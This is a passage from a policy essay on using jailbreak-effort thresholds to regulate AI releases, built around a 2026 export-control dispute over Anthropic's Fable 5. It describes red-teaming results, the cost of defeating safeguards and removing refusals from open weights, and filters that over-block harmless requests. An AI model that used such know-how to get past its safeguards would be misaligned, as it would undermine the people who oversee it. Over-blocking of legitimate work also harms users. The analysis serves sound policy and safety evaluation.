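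Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In the company's tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic describes the work as routine defence that Fable 5's filters blocked only as a precaution.

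The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its comparison doesn't fully answer the government's concern. SecureBio describes fears that people could get around the safeguards and reach the offensive abilities underneath, so officials were worried about what the technique might lead to. Anthropic was judging what the technique had produced so far.

The two sides settled in stages. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, citing "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with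 Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the main technical change as a single filter tuned to block one technique. Anthropic reports that the filter stops that technique more than 99 percent of the time, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear which measured weakness the export controls were meant to address. Blocking one technique also doesn't show how long it would take to find another, and Anthropic's account gives no estimate of that.

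The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

An effort threshold agreed in advance would not have settled this dispute by itself, because people could still disagree about what counts as defeating the safeguards. Amazon had defeated them if getting any reply that the filters should block is enough, but nobody had if it takes a universal jailbreak. If it means getting help that weaker models can't give, the answer depends on Anthropic's comparison, which an independent tester could have repeated. An agreed goal, a list of comparison models and a deadline for testing might have let officials decide before the shutdown instead of during it.

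A rule based on effort alone would also have had odd results. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 took far less effort to jailbreak than Fable 5, so the rule would have restricted Grok first. But there is a case for holding Fable 5 to a higher standard, since Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other. The effort threshold, X, therefore has to rise with a model's capabilities.

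### The argument for a threshold

An argument for letting X decide a release needs five premises:

1. Tests bound what real attackers can do.
2. X corresponds to an acceptable level of risk.
3. The measured figure stays valid after release.
4. Developers cannot tune their safeguards to the test.
5. Holding one model to X reduces total risk even when other models are weaker.

**Tests and real attackers.** A failed attack sets a lower bound on effort only for the kind of attacker who tried it. GPT-5.5 withstood FAR.AI's whole search, although specialists had already broken its cyber safeguards. If a threshold covers only a stated class of attackers, the developer can test with a sample of that class and add a margin by hiring better testers and giving them more time. This works fairly well for novices, who are easy to recruit, but nobody can recruit a representative sample of foreign intelligence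 services. Outside attackers can at least show when the margin is too small. Under its policy, Anthropic aims to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Any bounty-winning jailbreak that those testers had missed would be evidence against a bound based on their work.

Nobody can calculate the effort threshold X from an acceptable number of deaths, because the number of attackers and their budgets are unknown. But many useful legal limits are conventions. A town can set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour without calculating how many deaths it will accept. This comparison is persuasive for common harms such as cybercrime, where a regulator could watch the results and adjust X, as towns adjust speed limits after counting accidents. It is much weaker for biological weapons, where there are too few cases to learn from and a single attack could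 be a catastrophe.

A measurement of the effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards does not stay valid indefinitely after release, because attackers share jailbreaks, invent new ones and get better AI assistants. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the measurement only has to hold until the next test, and the company can patch or withdraw the model if the required effort falls. Neither remedy works for open weights that people have already downloaded. Since stripping a large open model of its refusals can cost less than $200, a threshold of even $1,000 would probably amount to a ban on releasing the weights of any model the rule covered. That may be the right policy for the most dangerous models, but a government should argue for it openly rather than introduce it as a side effect of a test.

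**Tuning to the test.** Anthropic trained its new filter on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and OpenAI checks that old jailbreaks stay blocked on new models. Both practices are sensible, but a test built from those jailbreaks would show improvement even if new ones were just as easy to find. Keeping the test attacks private and using new testers reduces this problem. A developer could also commission several tests and report only the best result. A model with a 20 percent chance of passing each test has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to register every test before it starts.

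Anthropic no longer promises to meet an absolute standard alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its earlier policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that one company would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve strong protection against misuse by states. OpenAI has also said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

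The Fable 5 episode supports this objection. If Anthropic's tests are right, switching the model off did not keep attackers from anything Amazon had found, because weaker models could do the same. The best reply is that when only the leading model has an ability, its safeguards are the main barrier to misuse until other models catch up. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up in cyber skills, so holding the leading model to X delays misuse by about that long. If a model is already behind, holding it to X achieves little unless a law also binds its competitors.

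So the full argument fails, mainly because nobody can connect X to a level of risk or rely on a test to cover the strongest attackers. A model that passes might still be dangerous. But a test can show that a model's safeguards are weak, because this requires only one successful attack that takes little effort.

### More modest uses

A rule that sets a minimum jailbreak cost relies on that asymmetry. A regulator could block the release of any model that someone can jailbreak for less than a low, fixed amount, and could check a reported jailbreak by running the attack again. Based on FAR.AI's modelled costs, a minimum of $1,000 would have ruled out Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology. Like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, such a rule would detect neglected safeguards but could not certify that a model is safe.

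Testers who compare a new version with an old one don't have to estimate how many attackers there are. They do have to attack both versions with current methods, because a figure from last year reflects last year's attacks. If each release is compared only with the one before it and may be 10 percent weaker, a difference well within the error of most tests, the seventh could be less than half as strong as the original. Anthropic's policy avoids this drift by always comparing with its first classifiers. But even requiring safeguards to be no weaker than before is too lenient when the new model can do much more harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

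Effort could also trigger a response after release. Under terms the developer and the regulator agreed beforehand, a credible report would lead to a new test within days. If the test confirmed a serious problem, the developer would restrict the affected function, and would withdraw the model only if that wasn't enough. Fable 5 already sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so while Anthropic investigated, it could presumably have sent that model every request to find vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal disputes about severity to an independent expert. A company could override the expert only if its leadership signed off, and the override would appear in published statistics.

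A single X also hides differences between attackers, which a range of requirements would show. A regulator might demand that none of several dozen novices succeed in a weekend and that specialists need at least 100 hours. Nobody can sample state-backed teams, so for them the developer would have to give outside reviewers a written argument instead. G42's levels express such a range in words. A range is harder to advertise than one number, but it shows which attackers the developer has tested against and which it has only reasoned about.

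### The cost to legitimate users

Stricter filters can meet almost any effort threshold, but they also block more harmless requests from honest users. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The filter it added to end the standoff flags harmless requests even more often during ordinary coding and debugging. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection with security.

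Because harmful requests are rare, a small error rate affects many people. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99 percent of those while wrongly blocking 0.5 percent of the rest. It will block about 500 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. A stricter setting that catches 99.9 percent but wrongly blocks 2 percent will block about 2,000.

Safeguards can also reduce safety. When they stop defenders from finding a flaw, it stays open to attackers who use other models. Anthropic considers searching for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find to be low-risk and mostly helpful to defenders, yet Fable 5's filters block a large fraction of low-risk requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses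 in their systems.

A threshold should therefore come with a ceiling on the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Developers may improve on both measures at once. OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Developers can also give approved defenders a less restricted version, as both companies do. The rule would then have to cover that version too, and an attacker's easiest way in might be to obtain approval under a false identity.

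### What a regulator or court could examine

A figure such as 100 hours would be nearly useless as evidence on its own. A regulator or court would first need a protocol, fixed before the test began, that specified the goal, the attackers' access and budget, the stopping rule, and how the testers would judge success. It would also need the records of every test, including those the company chose not to publish. SecureBio notes that companies currently often define the scope of outside biological testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on the results.

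The testers' skill should be checked separately, for example by having the same people attack an older system that others have already broken. If they can't break that either, their failure against the new model is only weak evidence that its safeguards are hard to defeat.

The number of testers limits what a test can show. If ten people from the stated class each try for 100 hours and all fail, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of such people would succeed in that time. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 testers, all failing, or 5,900 hours of work. At $500 an hour for specialists, that would cost nearly $3 million for one class of attacker and one goal. If some attacks succeed, it is more cautious to compare X with the lower end of the confidence interval, which for the human attacks on Constitutional Classifiers is about 660 hours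 instead of 3,700.

The result also needs an expiry date. If attackers' improving methods halve the necessary effort every h months, a safeguard measured at effort E stays above X for

h × log₂(E/X)

months. With E at 400 hours, X at 100 and h at six months, the result would last a year. Nobody has measured h reliably, and a single discovery can make the figure obsolete overnight, so the date should be the latest at which the result lapses. A public universal jailbreak, a major change to the filters or the release of a much stronger model for attackers to use should end it sooner. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and California's law, already commits the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk may no longer hold. A regulator could ask for that list and check whether any of the conditions has occurred.
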